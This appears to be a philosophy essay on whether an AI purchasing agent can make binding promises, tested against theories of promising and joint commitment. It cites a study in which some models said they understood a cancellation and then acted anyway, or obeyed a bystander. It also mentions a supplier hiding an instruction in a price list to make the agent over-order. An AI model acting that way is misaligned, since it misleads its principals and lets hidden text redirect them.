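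If people can give the status of promisor to a company, which has no body or mind, it is hard to see why they couldn't give it to a program. In some ways the program is the better candidate. The café's agent can read the roaster's message, reply and place an order itself, while a company needs somebody to do these things on its behalf.

But that dependence on people also makes a company's promise worth having. Searle says that a corporation amounts to a group of people in legal relationships, such as its president and stockholders. When a company owes money, a manager reads the contract, sees that payment is due and arranges it. If the payment is late, the creditor complains to someone who may be embarrassed, or at least worried about the firm's reputation. A company can keep a promise without having a mind because its obligations give these people reasons to act.

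The café's agent also has people behind it, but they are the café's people and they handle the café's debts. This makes the agent seem more like a corporate officer than like the corporation itself. When a corporation's president signs on its behalf, the corporation owes the money, not the president.

Searle's remarks on chess support the same conclusion. Blindfold players have queens without any physical pieces, so having a queen is a matter of what the player may do in the game. A wooden queen only marks this. The agent's message could similarly mark an obligation that the café has.

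### Two objections

Critics object that practice theories explain the word "promise" but leave morality out. Searle argued that an obligation follows from plain facts. If Tom says "I hereby promise to give Mary five dollars", he has promised, so he has undertaken an obligation, so he has one, so he ought to pay. Zaibert and Smith (2007), in *The Varieties of Normativity*, reply that this shows only what promising means, and that the resulting "ought" is not a moral one. A gang member who promises to beat someone up may owe the beating under the gang's rules, but he has no moral reason to carry it out. Searle conceded that whether the institution of promising is good or evil is a further question.

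Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. On Searle's later theory, a sentence is a promise only because a community has given it that status, and giving something a status already means attaching rights and duties to it. So "Tom promised" is not the plain fact the argument needs. The roaster can't derive an obligation just by accurately describing the agent's logged output, because calling that output the agent's promise already assumes that the agent can owe something.

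The objection works against Searle's derivation but not against every practice theory. Rawls's principle of fairness supplies the missing moral step, and it also explains why the gang's rules don't bind, since the gang isn't a just institution. But this reply works only for promisors who benefit from the practice, and the café's agent probably doesn't.

The other objection is that strangers seem able to make promises without sharing any practice. For example, two sailors from distant countries might be shipwrecked together, and one might convey by gestures that she will fetch water in the morning if the other tends the fire tonight. If he stays up all night and she fetches nothing, he seems to have a real grievance. As Norris notes, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that the wrong in breaking a promise doesn't depend on a social practice.

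Hume would deny that people who had never known society could make promises, even if they could read each other's thoughts. He also thought that very little experience of society is enough to teach the practice of promising, and both sailors have had plenty. Searle could add that they created a small institution on the spot, as Sally's friends did. This is a possible answer, but if any successful promise between strangers counts as a new practice, no example could ever show that promises don't need one.

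### Whether acceptance is enough

On Searle's theory, then, people could create obligations for AI agents by accepting that agents have them. This would take practical arrangements as well as a change in how people talk. A company has an address, officers and usually some assets, and an agent would need equivalents, such as funds to pay from and a way to receive and act on complaints. If traders provided these and generally treated agents as owing what they promised, the roaster could rightly demand April's order from the agent.

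The agent's obligation would rest on acceptance, as money and the debts of limited companies do, and it would be genuine in the same way that a company's debt is. It would be a moral obligation only if the agent also had a stake in the practice, as Rawls's principle requires, or some other moral reason to keep its word.

Acceptance may not be necessary, either. *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* argues that people have human rights even where nobody recognises them, and that Searle's theory can't adequately account for this. If some obligations also exist without recognition, an agent that really understood its promise might owe the roaster something even if traders didn't think so, though that obligation would have to come from something other than the practice.

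## Testing the promise by expectations and by the power to bind oneself

Some philosophers who think promises can bind without a social practice say the duty comes from the expectations that the promisor has deliberately raised in the promisee. Others say the promisor has the power to take on a duty simply by communicating the intention to do so. Expectation theories make it fairly easy to hold the café to what the agent said. Power theories require more of the promisor, and they raise the question of whether an AI agent can have duties at all.

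### Scanlon's Principle F

T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that breaking a promise is wrong for much the same reason that misleading people is wrong. In one example, a man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. According to Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, the man would have behaved no differently without the promise, so any plans he based on it can't explain why telling the story is wrong. Scanlon's explanation is that people want assurance about some things whether or not they can act on it.

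His Principle F sets out when giving an assurance creates a duty to perform. Applied to the roaster, it has six conditions:

1. The speaker voluntarily and intentionally leads the roaster to expect the monthly orders, unless the roaster agrees to go without them.
2. The speaker knows that the roaster wants to be assured of this.
3. The speaker is trying to give that assurance, and has good reason to think it has succeeded.
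4. The roaster knows that the speaker has these beliefs and intentions.
5. The speaker intends the roaster to know this, and knows that the roaster does.
6. The roaster knows that the speaker has this knowledge and intention.

If all six hold, the speaker must place the orders unless the roaster consents to a change or the speaker has some special justification.

If the speaker is the agent, the second condition looks the easiest to meet, because the agent's context window may include a message in which the roaster wrote "I need to know before I buy beans". The other five all depend on the agent's intentions, even those about the roaster's knowledge, since nobody can know that an agent has an intention if it has none. So a sceptic about machine intentions will say that the agent fails all five.

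Now suppose the speaker is the café. Its manager set up the agent to arrange standing orders, because suppliers give better prices to customers whose orders they can predict. The manager is copied in on the conversation, reads the roaster's question and the agent's answer, and is pleased when the roaster replies, "Great, I'll buy ahead." The manager has used the agent to raise an expectation, knows that the roaster wanted it, and has good reason to think that the roaster now has it. The roaster can see the manager's address on the emails, so both sides know all this. Under Principle F, the café then has a duty to order, even though a program wrote the sentence.

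Principle F is harder to apply to a manager who never reads the messages, because the manager doesn't know what this roaster wanted or what the agent told it. But Scanlon has a weaker principle for such cases, which Owens quotes as requiring people to take "due care" not to lead others into reasonable but false expectations when they have good reason to think that relying on those expectations would cause significant loss. A café that lets a program negotiate unsupervised probably has good reason to think so.

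The café owes something different in each case. Someone who has only raised an expectation can warn the other person in time, or compensate them, instead of doing what was expected. Owens and Scanlon agree that the compensation should leave the person as well off as if the false expectation had never arisen. Suppose the roaster paid £320 for April's beans and can resell them for £250. The careless café owes £70, or nothing if it gave warning before the roaster bought them. The café that gave a full assurance owes the roaster a £600 order.

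Principle F also explains why a broken promise wrongs the promisee in particular, which is difficult to explain on practice theories. If breaking a promise were mainly a way of free-riding on everyone who keeps their word, all of them would have the same complaint against the café. But we expect the apology to go to the promisee, as van Roojen points out in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*. Scanlon's theory supports this expectation, because it was the promisee's expectations that the promisor raised.

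### The circle, and whether a good track record breaks it

According to Scanlon, the café must order in April because the roaster expects it to. But if the roaster expects the order because the café's promise obliges it to order, then the duty and the expectation each depend on the other. The philosophers Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace pressed this objection in 2003. Their solution was to bring back the social practice, which gives the roaster an initial reason to expect the order before Principle F applies.

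Scanlon replies that "I promise to be there" amounts to "I will be there. Trust me." The speaker claims to intend to come, and makes clear that they want the listener to believe this and that they would think it wrong not to turn up. Stating the intention already creates some expectation, and therefore some duty. Acknowledging that duty makes the expectation firmer, which strengthens the duty.

Van Roojen thinks this is nearly enough. He describes how he and his partner lost each other on the road to Nebraska while moving house, before mobile phones were common. Each decided to ring his parents, and they called about five minutes apart. Calling made sense for each of them only if the other called too, yet both were right to call. People can reason their way to a shared expectation if something gives them a weak reason to start. Van Roojen says that for a promise, this reason is that people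 generally tell the truth about what they intend.

If an agent's plans don't survive the end of a run, its statement of intention is a poor initial reason to expect it to act, and a track record would be a better one. Suppose the café's agent has placed 97 of the last 100 orders it said it would place. The roaster can then expect April's order without assuming that anyone owes it, which avoids the circularity.

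There may no longer be a promise either. Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, imagines a student, Jacob, whose father fears he will join the army. Jacob doesn't promise not to, but he explains that he opposes the war, has bad shins and plans to go to university with his girlfriend. His father wants the assurance, Jacob means to give it, and both know this. Then the relationship ends, Jacob changes his mind about the war, and he prepares to enlist. Lewinsohn argues that Jacob doesn't owe it to his father to stay home, though he would if he had promised. If that is right, Principle F is false as it stands, because Jacob seems to have met its conditions.

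Owens has a similar example. You want me to stay away from a party, and I tell you that my doctor says a vaccine will keep me in bed for two days. That may reassure you more than my word would, but if the doctor turns out to be wrong, I am free to go. Likewise, the 97% record is an excellent reason to expect the order, but no reason to think that anyone has a duty to place it.

One might object that this is a record of keeping promises. Perhaps the agent kept ordering when other suppliers were cheaper, and stopped only when the promisee agreed. The roaster would then expect the order because the agent had promised it. Lewinsohn has a case for this too. Jonah reassures his father that he won't go to a secular college, partly because a respected rabbi has ruled that nobody may do so without their parents' consent. His father can now expect Jonah to stay away unless his father consents, even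 if Jonah's preferences change, which is exactly what a promise would have led him to expect. But the rabbi turns out to have been mistaken, and Jonah enrols without breaking his word.

So measured reliability lets the roaster escape the circle, but gives it only a forecast. Van Roojen's reasoning goes further only if the promisor treats the roaster's expectation as a further reason to perform. A manager who knows that the roaster has bought beans can do that, but no success rate, however high, shows that the agent does.

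A speaker can turn a forecast back into a promise by guaranteeing it. In Owens's example, someone selling a house guarantees that it won't subside. The seller is promising to shore the house up or pay if it sinks, not claiming to control the ground. The café, or the company that supplies its agent, could similarly guarantee that the orders will arrive and agree to pay £70 for any that don't, which would give the roaster a promise from someone with the money to keep it.

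Scanlon's theory has a further drawback for anyone who distrusts AI agents. A roaster who doubted the agent's sentence formed no expectation, so Principle F gives it no claim. Scanlon discusses a "Profligate Pal" who borrows money after breaking so many promises that the lender doesn't expect to be repaid. He thinks Pal should repay out of gratitude. Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, replies that Pal owes the money simply because he promised, and that otherwise people with bad records could never redeem themselves by keeping their word. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, likewise objects that the theory wrongly leaves some people unable to make binding promises. In business, the theory would perversely mean that a café with a notoriously unreliable agent owed its suppliers less than a café with a dependable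 one.

### Raz and the power to bind oneself

Joseph Raz avoided these problems by leaving the promisee's expectations out. In his view, a promisor takes on an obligation by communicating an intention to take it on in that very act. He called the ability to create or cancel duties by acts intended to do so a normative power. Many acts change people's duties without being exercises of such a power. Moving house changes someone's legal position, but people don't usually move for that purpose, whereas they sign a will in order to change the legal position.

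To promise in this sense, a speaker must understand what an obligation is, intend to acquire one, and communicate that intention. The agent's sentence communicates something, and the model behind it can produce an explanation of what an obligation is. The difficulty is whether the agent intends to acquire one, as it was with Searle's essential condition.

Raz also had to explain why anyone has this power, and he held that promises bind "because it is desirable to make it possible for people to bind themselves". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that the power gives people more control over their lives, though institutions need a somewhat different explanation. The café plainly gains from being able to bind itself, but the agent has no obvious life to control. Other people might benefit if the agent could bind itself, but they gain little when the café behind it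 can make the promise.

Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, objects that even if a power would be good to have, it doesn't follow that anyone has it. A university dean can suspend students if the rules say so, even if a committee would do it better. Murphy thinks Raz treats morality as though a sensible legislator had written it, so that any rule that would be good to have is already in force. By the same reasoning, governments might have moral authority over their subjects just because it would be useful if they did.

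This objection looks stronger for AI agents. It might be very convenient for online trade if agents could bind themselves, but it is hard to believe that convenience could give a program a moral duty. Murphy's alternative is Hume's view that a power to promise requires a social practice.

### Owens and the promisee's authority

Owens gives a different reason for having promises. People often want the right to decide what someone else does, not just information about what that person will do. If you promise me a lift home, I get to decide whether you must drive me, even if walking would be better for me. The promisor gives up a little authority over their own conduct, and the promisee accepts it.

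A promisor therefore needs some authority over its own conduct that it can give away. Employees have this even though they take orders at work, because much of their lives is their own. The café's agent doesn't seem to have any. The café can rewrite the agent's instructions, and the agent has no right to decide anything it does for the café. The café, however, has a right to choose its supplier and can give part of that right to the roaster.

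The agent should also treat the promise as the promisee's to enforce or waive. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* tests this almost directly in simulated workplace chats. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the promisee had directly cancelled it. It typically replied that it understood, then acted anyway a few turns later. With no instructions about who could cancel, the larger Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague other than the promisee directly told it to, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%.

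Adding a paragraph specifying who could cancel raised gpt-6.1-sol's rate of fully correct responses from 50% to 81%. So a good model can usually respect the promisee's authority if the operator tells it to. But the operator can delete the paragraph, which is another reason to think that the promisee's authority came from the operator.

### Shiffrin and autonomy

Seana Shiffrin compares promising with consent. If people had complete control over their own bodies and homes but couldn't let anyone else in, they couldn't see a doctor, share a house or touch a friend. Shiffrin thinks that no plausible idea of autonomy could leave out the power to consent, and she argues that the same is true of promising.

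Her main example is two friends who are thinking of moving to the same city. One badly wants to move, but only if the other comes too, and he has attractive alternatives. If they can only tell each other their current intentions, the keener friend is in a weak position because she has no authority over his decision. She may hold back, offer favours or keep arguing her case, and any of these could damage the friendship. A promise solves the problem because he transfers his right to change his mind to her.

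The small roaster is in a similar position, since it has to buy beans while the café remains free to look at other suppliers. But the inequality is between the roaster and the café, so only the café's promise would correct it. The agent has no rival plans of its own to give up. Shiffrin's promisor is an autonomous person who could have kept the right to do otherwise. Only a very different agent, with projects of its own and some right to pursue them, would fit that description.

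Her theory does help a sceptical roaster in one way. It doesn't require the promisee to believe that the promisor will perform, so the café can owe the order even if the roaster never trusted the agent.

### Whether an AI agent can have duties at all

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) distinguishes two camps in the debate about AI and moral agency. One holds that a sufficiently complex system could in principle have the capacities that matter, such as rationality and moral judgement. The other holds that today's systems don't qualify, because they aren't conscious, don't understand morality and have no internal states that are really about anything. On this second view, a system may do what there is good reason to do, but it doesn't do it for that reason.

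The first camp's case starts from what duties do. A duty counts in favour of some actions and rules out others, so whoever has one must be able to recognise it and act on it. It isn't obvious that this requires feelings. A bookkeeper who pays an invoice because the firm owes the money has done her duty, whether or not she feels anything about it. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness. The thesis opens with an alien, TJ, who speaks English and deals with people, but whose inner workings are unknown. If TJ behaved just as a moral agent should, would we stop considering it one on learning that its brain was made of gummy worms? Anyone who answers "no" can't dismiss the café's agent just because of what it is made of.

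The other camp can reply that behaving as a duty requires isn't the same as having one. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold, but not because it thinks people are shivering. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that we can judge a language model's output by moral and other norms without the model being a fit subject of responsibility. Similarly, a map can be misleading without having failed in any duty. A promisor also gives up some freedom. If nothing is good or bad for an agent, it is unclear what it loses when its options narrow, and saying that it "bound itself" may mean only that a setting changed.

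The argument from interests seems stronger for promises than for other duties. A system could have a duty not to mislead the roaster without giving up anything, as long as it understood what misleading someone does to them. But Owens and Shiffrin both think a promisor transfers something of its own. Responsiveness to reasons may therefore be enough for some duties but not for promissory ones.

Semler separates two levels of moral agency. At the lower level, an agent's actions can be morally wrong, which requires the ability to act intentionally and a grasp of moral concepts. At the higher level, the agent is also responsible for those wrongs, which requires moral understanding and the ability to respond to moral reasons. Young children are at the lower level. A child who punches a classmate does something wrong, even though we don't hold her fully responsible. Semler contrasts this with a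 computer that "does the wrong thing" when it malfunctions, where "wrong" means only that it isn't working as it should. If the roaster says in April that the agent did the wrong thing, the roaster might also mean only that it malfunctioned.

Semler concluded in January 2025 that existing language models didn't reach even the lower level, because they lacked mental states and had only minimal moral competence. Models have improved a great deal since then. Better behaviour is evidence of greater competence and, on some theories of mind, of mental states, so this conclusion needs regular checking. If agents do reach the lower level, one that dropped April's order might wrong the roaster without being fully responsible for it, like a child who breaks a promise.

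## Testing the promise as a joint commitment

In the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's theory of promises, two parties who openly agree on a plan bind each other just by doing so, and the resulting obligation isn't a moral one. Agreeing in this way seems less demanding than having moral understanding or authority over one's own life. If she is right, the café's agent might be bound without being a moral agent.

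### How two parties bind each other

Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, starts with a decision that someone makes alone. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and is annoyed with herself when she notices. Even if she picked the café on a whim, she has made a mistake, because her decision committed her to going there and she hadn't changed her mind. She could have ended the commitment at any moment by changing her mind.

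A joint commitment has two or more people behind it. It works like this:

1. Each party openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the other. Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily says "Yes! Let's."
2. This is common knowledge between them, so each knows that both have done it, knows that the other knows, and so on.
3. They are now committed as one, and must act together roughly as a single person with that plan would. Each has a part to play, but only because of the commitment they share.
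4. Neither can cancel it alone, unless they have an understanding that allows this.
5. Each has the standing to demand that the other conform, and to rebuke the other for failing to.

The last step depends on who made the commitment. In Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), José and Marta are walking to the bank when José stops. Because Marta helped settle what the two of them would do, she can demand that he keep walking, while a bystander can't. She can demand this even if she was privately planning to start a quarrel halfway so that they would never get there.

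*So Close and Yet So Far* (Salice and Massin, 2025) sets out Gilbert's definition of a promise as a joint commitment to a plan in which the promisor does something. On this definition, both sides must create the commitment through explicit expressions, so the agent's sentence about 40 kg a month isn't yet a promise. It becomes one when the roaster replies, "Great, I'll buy ahead."

The roaster then has an obligation too. In Gilbert's example, someone accepts the promise of a phone call and then takes the phone off the hook, and the caller can complain. The café's side could similarly complain if the roaster accepted the promise and then blocked the agent's emails.

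Salice and Massin doubt that every promise needs acceptance. Laura tells her flatmate Sam, "I promise to go for a run at 5 pm." Sam carries on washing up and says nothing, but if he needs her room at five, he can hold her to it. That seems right about Laura's promise. But Salice and Massin agree that a promise to sell someone a house at the best price does need acceptance, and the café's promise to buy coffee is much more like the house promise.

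### Obligations that aren't moral

Gilbert argues that joint commitments can't get their binding force from morality, because people also make them for immoral purposes. Two burglars who have agreed to meet at midnight can each demand that the other turn up, though morally neither should make the demand or give in to it. She would say the same of the gang member who promised a beating.

She also argues that a general moral requirement would give everyone the same standing to complain. This argument is less convincing, because a moral theory such as Scanlon's can also single out the promisee.

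If Gilbert is right, the agent needs to be able to decide something, as Sophia did, and to do so jointly with somebody else. It doesn't need moral concepts or a stake in the practice of promising. Among theories under which the agent itself would be bound, Gilbert's conditions are probably the easiest for an AI to meet.

It also gives the roaster less. If April's order doesn't arrive, the roaster may rebuke the agent, but it can't conclude from the joint commitment alone that the agent acted immorally. Gilbert leaves open whether morality also requires people to keep their joint commitments. A rebuke is useful if it embarrasses the other side or leads to payment, but the agent has no money and may be unable to feel embarrassment.

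### Whether the agent can be a party

Gilbert treats readiness as a state of the will, so anyone who is sure that the agent has no will can conclude that it cannot be ready. Anyone who isn't sure of that needs a way to look for a will. De Kenessey, in *Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation*, describes deciding by its effects. Someone who has decided to do something tends to take the necessary steps, avoids actions that would rule it out, and stops treating the question as open. By this standard, an agent that compares all suppliers afresh each month never decided anything about April.

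Forgetting a decision doesn't cancel it. Sophia's decision still stood while she walked the wrong way, so she was making a mistake, and once she noticed, she recognised the decision as hers. But when an April run comes across the March message in a log, the model may treat it as a settled decision or as one more fact about the supplier.

Common knowledge is a smaller problem than it looks. Singh points out that programs can't be sure their last message arrived, but neither can people who write letters, and they still make agreements by post. An order number that both sides can look up should be enough. A more serious problem arises if the roaster thinks a person at the café wrote the message. The roaster has then expressed readiness to be committed with that person, and it is hard to see how this could create a joint commitment with a program.

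The agent looks weakest on the standing to rebuke. Suppose a delivery is late and the agent writes, "You agreed to deliver on Monday." The roaster will probably apologise, but the apology is meant for the café. If the café's manager decides to let the matter go, the complaint is over. A human buyer would be in the same position about the coffee, but she can also make agreements of her own, such as swapping shifts with a colleague, and complain in her own name if he lets her down. The agent doesn't seem to have any such agreements. Models also don't reliably respect the other side's standing. In the simulated chats of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, nearly all of them obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise.

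Gilbert also describes an arrangement that suits the café much better. Jane tells her husband Tom, "You decide where we go," and he says "Okay!" From then on, Tom's decisions commit them both. People can jointly commit themselves in advance to the outcome of a particular process, within limits. So the manager could write, "Our agent will settle quantities and prices with you, up to £700 a month," and the roaster could agree. A deal for £600 a month would then commit the café and the roaster to each other. The agent would be part of the process and wouldn't need a will or any standing of its own.

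### Bratman and de Kenessey

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that sharing an intention does not by itself create obligations between people. On his account, each person has their own intentions, which last only as long as the other person's do, and their detailed plans fit together. If two people are painting a house, one might buy the paint and the other the brushes. They are also ready to help each other when something goes wrong.

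Gilbert and Bratman disagree about two hikers, Ned and Pam, who intend to climb to the top together until Ned changes his mind. Gilbert thinks Pam is right to protest, which suggests that Ned can't cancel their shared intention alone. *Intuitions about joint commitment* quotes Bratman's reply that Ned and Pam no longer share the intention once Ned has changed his mind.

An AI agent could probably share an intention in the way Bratman describes. It can order on the first of the month because the roaster roasts on the third, and move the date if a machine breaks down. But if it switches to the rival charging £13 a kilo, the shared intention ends. The roaster is left with £320 worth of beans and has no grounds for complaint, unless somebody also gave it a promise or an assurance.

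Bratman's account seems right for a café that has ordered 40 kg every month without saying it would continue. Gilbert's fits better once the roaster has asked whether it will and received an answer, because the roaster asked in order to stop the café from changing its mind on its own.

De Kenessey agrees with Gilbert that a successful promise produces a joint decision, but disagrees about how people reach it. Friends choosing a restaurant often wait for everyone to say yes, but they could also let a suggestion stand unless somebody objects. De Kenessey thinks an offer works the first way and a promise the second. So the roaster may already have a promise if it reads the agent's message and doesn't reply, provided the agent invited objections rather than asking for a yes.

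The same idea explains why the rules for release differ between the two parties. If the roaster suggests dropping May's order, the suggestion takes effect unless the café objects. But if the café suggests it, the roaster has to agree explicitly, because the café bears the burden of the promise and will be too keen to escape it. So if the café's agent writes "We'll skip May unless we hear from you" and the roaster doesn't reply, the café is still committed to the order.

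De Kenessey also requires good faith. In an example he takes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, Diego sells Cora a forged Van Gogh for $1,000, and her promise to pay doesn't bind her. An honest Diego would have objected to the promise himself, since he knew her reason for making it was false. The same requirement protects a café if a supplier hides an instruction in its price list that makes the café's agent promise to buy 400 kg. The supplier knows the café has no good reason to buy so much, so it can't hold the café to the promise.

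Requiring good faith creates a problem when the promisor lacks it. De Kenessey says that nobody can make a joint decision while only pretending to deliberate. Taken strictly, this might let a café escape its promises by showing that it had told its agent to say anything that would get a low price. That can't be right, for the same reason that the swindler still owes the £500.

His theory also doesn't offer the agent Gilbert's way of being bound without relying on morality. He takes it as evident that joint decisions bind and doesn't explain why, and he says that someone who ignores a joint decision wrongs the other person.

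### Whether people feel committed to machines

Roboticists have a practical interest in whether robots can make commitments, because people who work with a robot need to be able to rely on it. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, discuss an objection they call "But robots can't commit!" According to this objection, keeping a commitment means resisting a more tempting option, which a robot can't do if it always does what its program values most. And if it is programmed to keep commitments, it seems to keep them because of the program rather than because it made them.

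Michael and Salice leave this question open and ask how to design robots that create a *sense* of commitment. Someone who picks up a ball while tidying may feel obliged to play fetch with his excited dog, though he would deny having promised the dog anything. A person could feel committed to a robot in this way, or feel that the robot is committed to them. The robot could have states that function as these feelings do in a person.

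Michael and Salice suggest six things that might help: a reputation to protect, emotions, eye contact, easily readable movements, close coordination and mutual support. Some of these are hard to build. A robot's face and body may not be able to produce the right signals, and people may find a close imitation of human expressions unsettling. For emotions, they would accept internal states that function like guilt. It is also difficult to make a robot detect when its partner needs extra help. An earlier museum guide robot called Rackham did a simple version of this. It made explicit agreements to show visitors round, checked that they were following, and waited if they fell behind.

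In *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort*, Székely, Powell and colleagues tested whether people feel committed to a robot that seems to make an effort. Their 26 participants played the video game Snake with what they believed was a humanoid robot in Genoa, but was actually an algorithm. Before each round, the robot appeared to decode a string of 3 or 12 distorted characters to unlock the game. The rounds became steadily more boring, and participants could end them at any time. They played for an average of 83.5 seconds after the longer strings and 74 seconds after the shorter ones. In an earlier experiment with the same game, participants knew that their partner was an algorithm, and its apparent effort made no significant difference.

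In *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021) studied promises directly, using a game with 162 participants. Each participant could end the game at once, with €5 for each player, or trust a partner. The partner could then take €14 and leave the participant with nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that gave the participant a five-in-six chance of €12. The partner was a lifelike robot, an actress or a box with a loudspeaker, and either promised to roll the die or gave a message without that promise.

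| Partner | Trusted without a promise | Trusted with a promise | Without a promise, if rated humanlike | With a promise, if rated humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 76% | 84% | 85% | 100% |
| Actress | 54% | 68% | 53% | 86% |
| Box | 74% | 79% | 80% | 79% |

Promises made no significant difference for any of the three partners overall. They did seem to matter to people who rated the actress as humanlike, and there was weaker evidence of the same pattern for the robot. These groups had only 10 to 15 people each. Participants also gave their ratings after playing, so trusting a partner may have made it seem more humanlike.

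People trusted the actress less than either machine. This is surprising because *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. The actress may have been off-putting because she had to recite a script with a blank face.

The café's agent has no face or body, so it most resembles the algorithm and the box, where effort and promises had no measurable effect. But unlike them, the agent can hold a conversation, so the roaster may well come to feel that it is committed. That feeling is poor evidence of an obligation. Powell and Michael, in *Feeling committed to a robot*, point out that a sense of commitment comes in degrees and can arise when nobody intended an obligation or believes one exists. They also warn that it could lead people to act against their own interests. In one study they cite, people followed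 a robot during a fire evacuation after watching it make navigation errors.

### When two copies of one model agree

Suppose the roaster also uses an agent, and both agents run on the same model. They exchange a few messages and settle on 40 kg a month at £15. Gilbert says a joint commitment needs the wills of at least two people. If there is only one will here, it might seem that there is no agreement.

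If the café and the roaster have both accepted that their agents will settle the terms, the parties are clearly the two businesses, just as two traders deal with each other even when the same exchange software handles both their orders.

It is harder to say whether the agents have also made a commitment of their own. If they are really one party, their agreement is like Sophia's decision about lunch. Even if she said "Agreed!" to herself, she could change her mind without asking anyone, and nobody could rebuke her for it.

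There are good reasons to count two parties, assuming that agents can be parties at all. Each run has its own context window. The café's agent may have been told that the manager would pay £16, and the roaster's agent that the roaster would accept £13.50. Neither can find this out except by asking, and either can refuse what the other proposes. Having the same weights doesn't seem to prevent an agreement, any more than thinking alike prevents one between twins. (How to count copies of a model in general is a separate problem.)

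The ability to refuse matters more than the number of copies. If the café runs one copy to buy coffee and another to protect its budget, the two might "agree" on a limit of £600 a month. But the manager can scrap the limit without consulting anyone, so it is only the café's own decision. Similarly, if one marketplace company runs the agents of two businesses and can rewrite both sets of instructions, it could end the agents' commitment by itself, which a joint commitment is supposed to rule out.

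An agreement between copies deserves extra checking even when there are clearly two parties. On de Kenessey's account, silence counts as acceptance because the other side has looked for objections, but two copies may well overlook the same thing. If both take "until June" to include June, neither will raise the ambiguity, and a manager who thought May's order was the last will get an unexpected bill for £600. Copies may also share a tendency to be accommodating. If the café's agent asks to drop the May order and the roaster's agent agrees at once, both sides have formally cancelled it, though the roaster itself might never have agreed. The roaster would be wise to let its agent make sales but have a person decide whether to release customers from their orders.

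## Finding who answers for a broken promise

Suppose it is now 4 April and the café's order hasn't come. The roaster has £320 worth of beans in the storeroom and the agent's March message. If a person had let the roaster down like this, the roaster would ask why, complain, expect an apology and some attempt to put things right, and trust that person less next time. The roaster can respond in all these ways in a chat with the café's agent, and the agent will reply fluently, but some of these responses achieve very little when the other party is a program.

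### Asking for reasons and laying blame

If the roaster asks what happened, the agent may reply that the café had more coffee in stock than expected. If a run on 1 April checked the stock and left a log, the agent could be reporting what the log contains. But a model can write an equally plausible explanation without a log.

In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) doubts that a chatbot's reasons are ever its own. Monti draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that competent speakers implicitly claim their words are true, appropriate and sincere, and that hearers may challenge any of these claims. Monti thinks a chatbot can't defend such claims because it has no direct access to the world, isn't a peer of the person it talks to, and has no inner states to be sincere about. People can at least refer back to something they experienced, even though they often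 explain themselves badly too.

The point about access to the world seems weaker for an agent that can check the café's stock, though the point about sincerity still applies. Monti suggests that explainable AI could narrow the gap, for instance by showing which training sources mattered most to an answer. That wouldn't help much with a missing order, because the roaster needs to know what ran on 1 April. The roaster should ask for the log as well as the agent's account.

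Blaming the agent may seem as pointless as shouting at a printer. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, disagree. They ask what blame is good for, and find that much of it doesn't depend on the target deserving the blame or even understanding it:

- Blame can change behaviour, if engineers respond to complaints or the system learns from them. A machine might even be easier to correct than a person, since it needn't suffer from weakness of will or start blaming others.
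- Blame can be a protest. People still condemn slaveholders who died long ago and can't reply.
- Blame shows bystanders which standards the speaker holds.
- Blame can be a way of changing a relationship, as when an employer stops trusting a butler to plan the staff rota.

They make an exception for retribution. Blame counts as retribution only if it hurts the agent, and they doubt that it can hurt current systems.

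The roaster could achieve most of this by blaming the café instead. Posting on a trade forum that the café's ordering is unreliable would warn other roasters, whoever is at fault. A complaint typed into the chat will change the agent's behaviour only if the café's system stores it or passes it on. Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine can let the real culprit off too easily, and they claim only that there is *some* reason to do it, which other reasons may outweigh. Those other reasons probably do outweigh it when the café has a manager the roaster can phone.

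### Whether the agent has anything to lose

The roaster can still stop trusting the agent. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that a speaker who isn't open to some such sanction can't make assertions at all. In their view, asserting is a social practice with norms, so others must be able to penalise a speaker who violates them. They think that language models trained to be accurate may produce genuine descriptions, but that these models still fail the test of sanction. The test has three elements:

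1. Hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to this.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn give the example of a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its credibility and it responds to them, yet nobody would say they are sanctioning it, because losing credibility isn't bad for a thermometer. Butlin and Viebahn don't offer a full theory of what it takes to have interests, but they suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings.

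The argument is about assertion, but it applies at least as well to promises, since Hume thought that promisors stake their future credibility. An AI agent might have something to lose in a few ways.

A developer can penalise a model during training for breaking its word, and the model will then do so less often. This shows that the model is sensitive to the penalty, but a thermometer is sensitive to temperature, so sensitivity alone doesn't show that the penalty is bad for the model. People would have reason to avoid punishment even if it taught them nothing. In training, the penalty is a number that the developer's software uses to adjust the weights, and it is unclear why a lower number should be bad for the model. In any case, a complaint from one roaster doesn't normally lead anyone to retrain the model.

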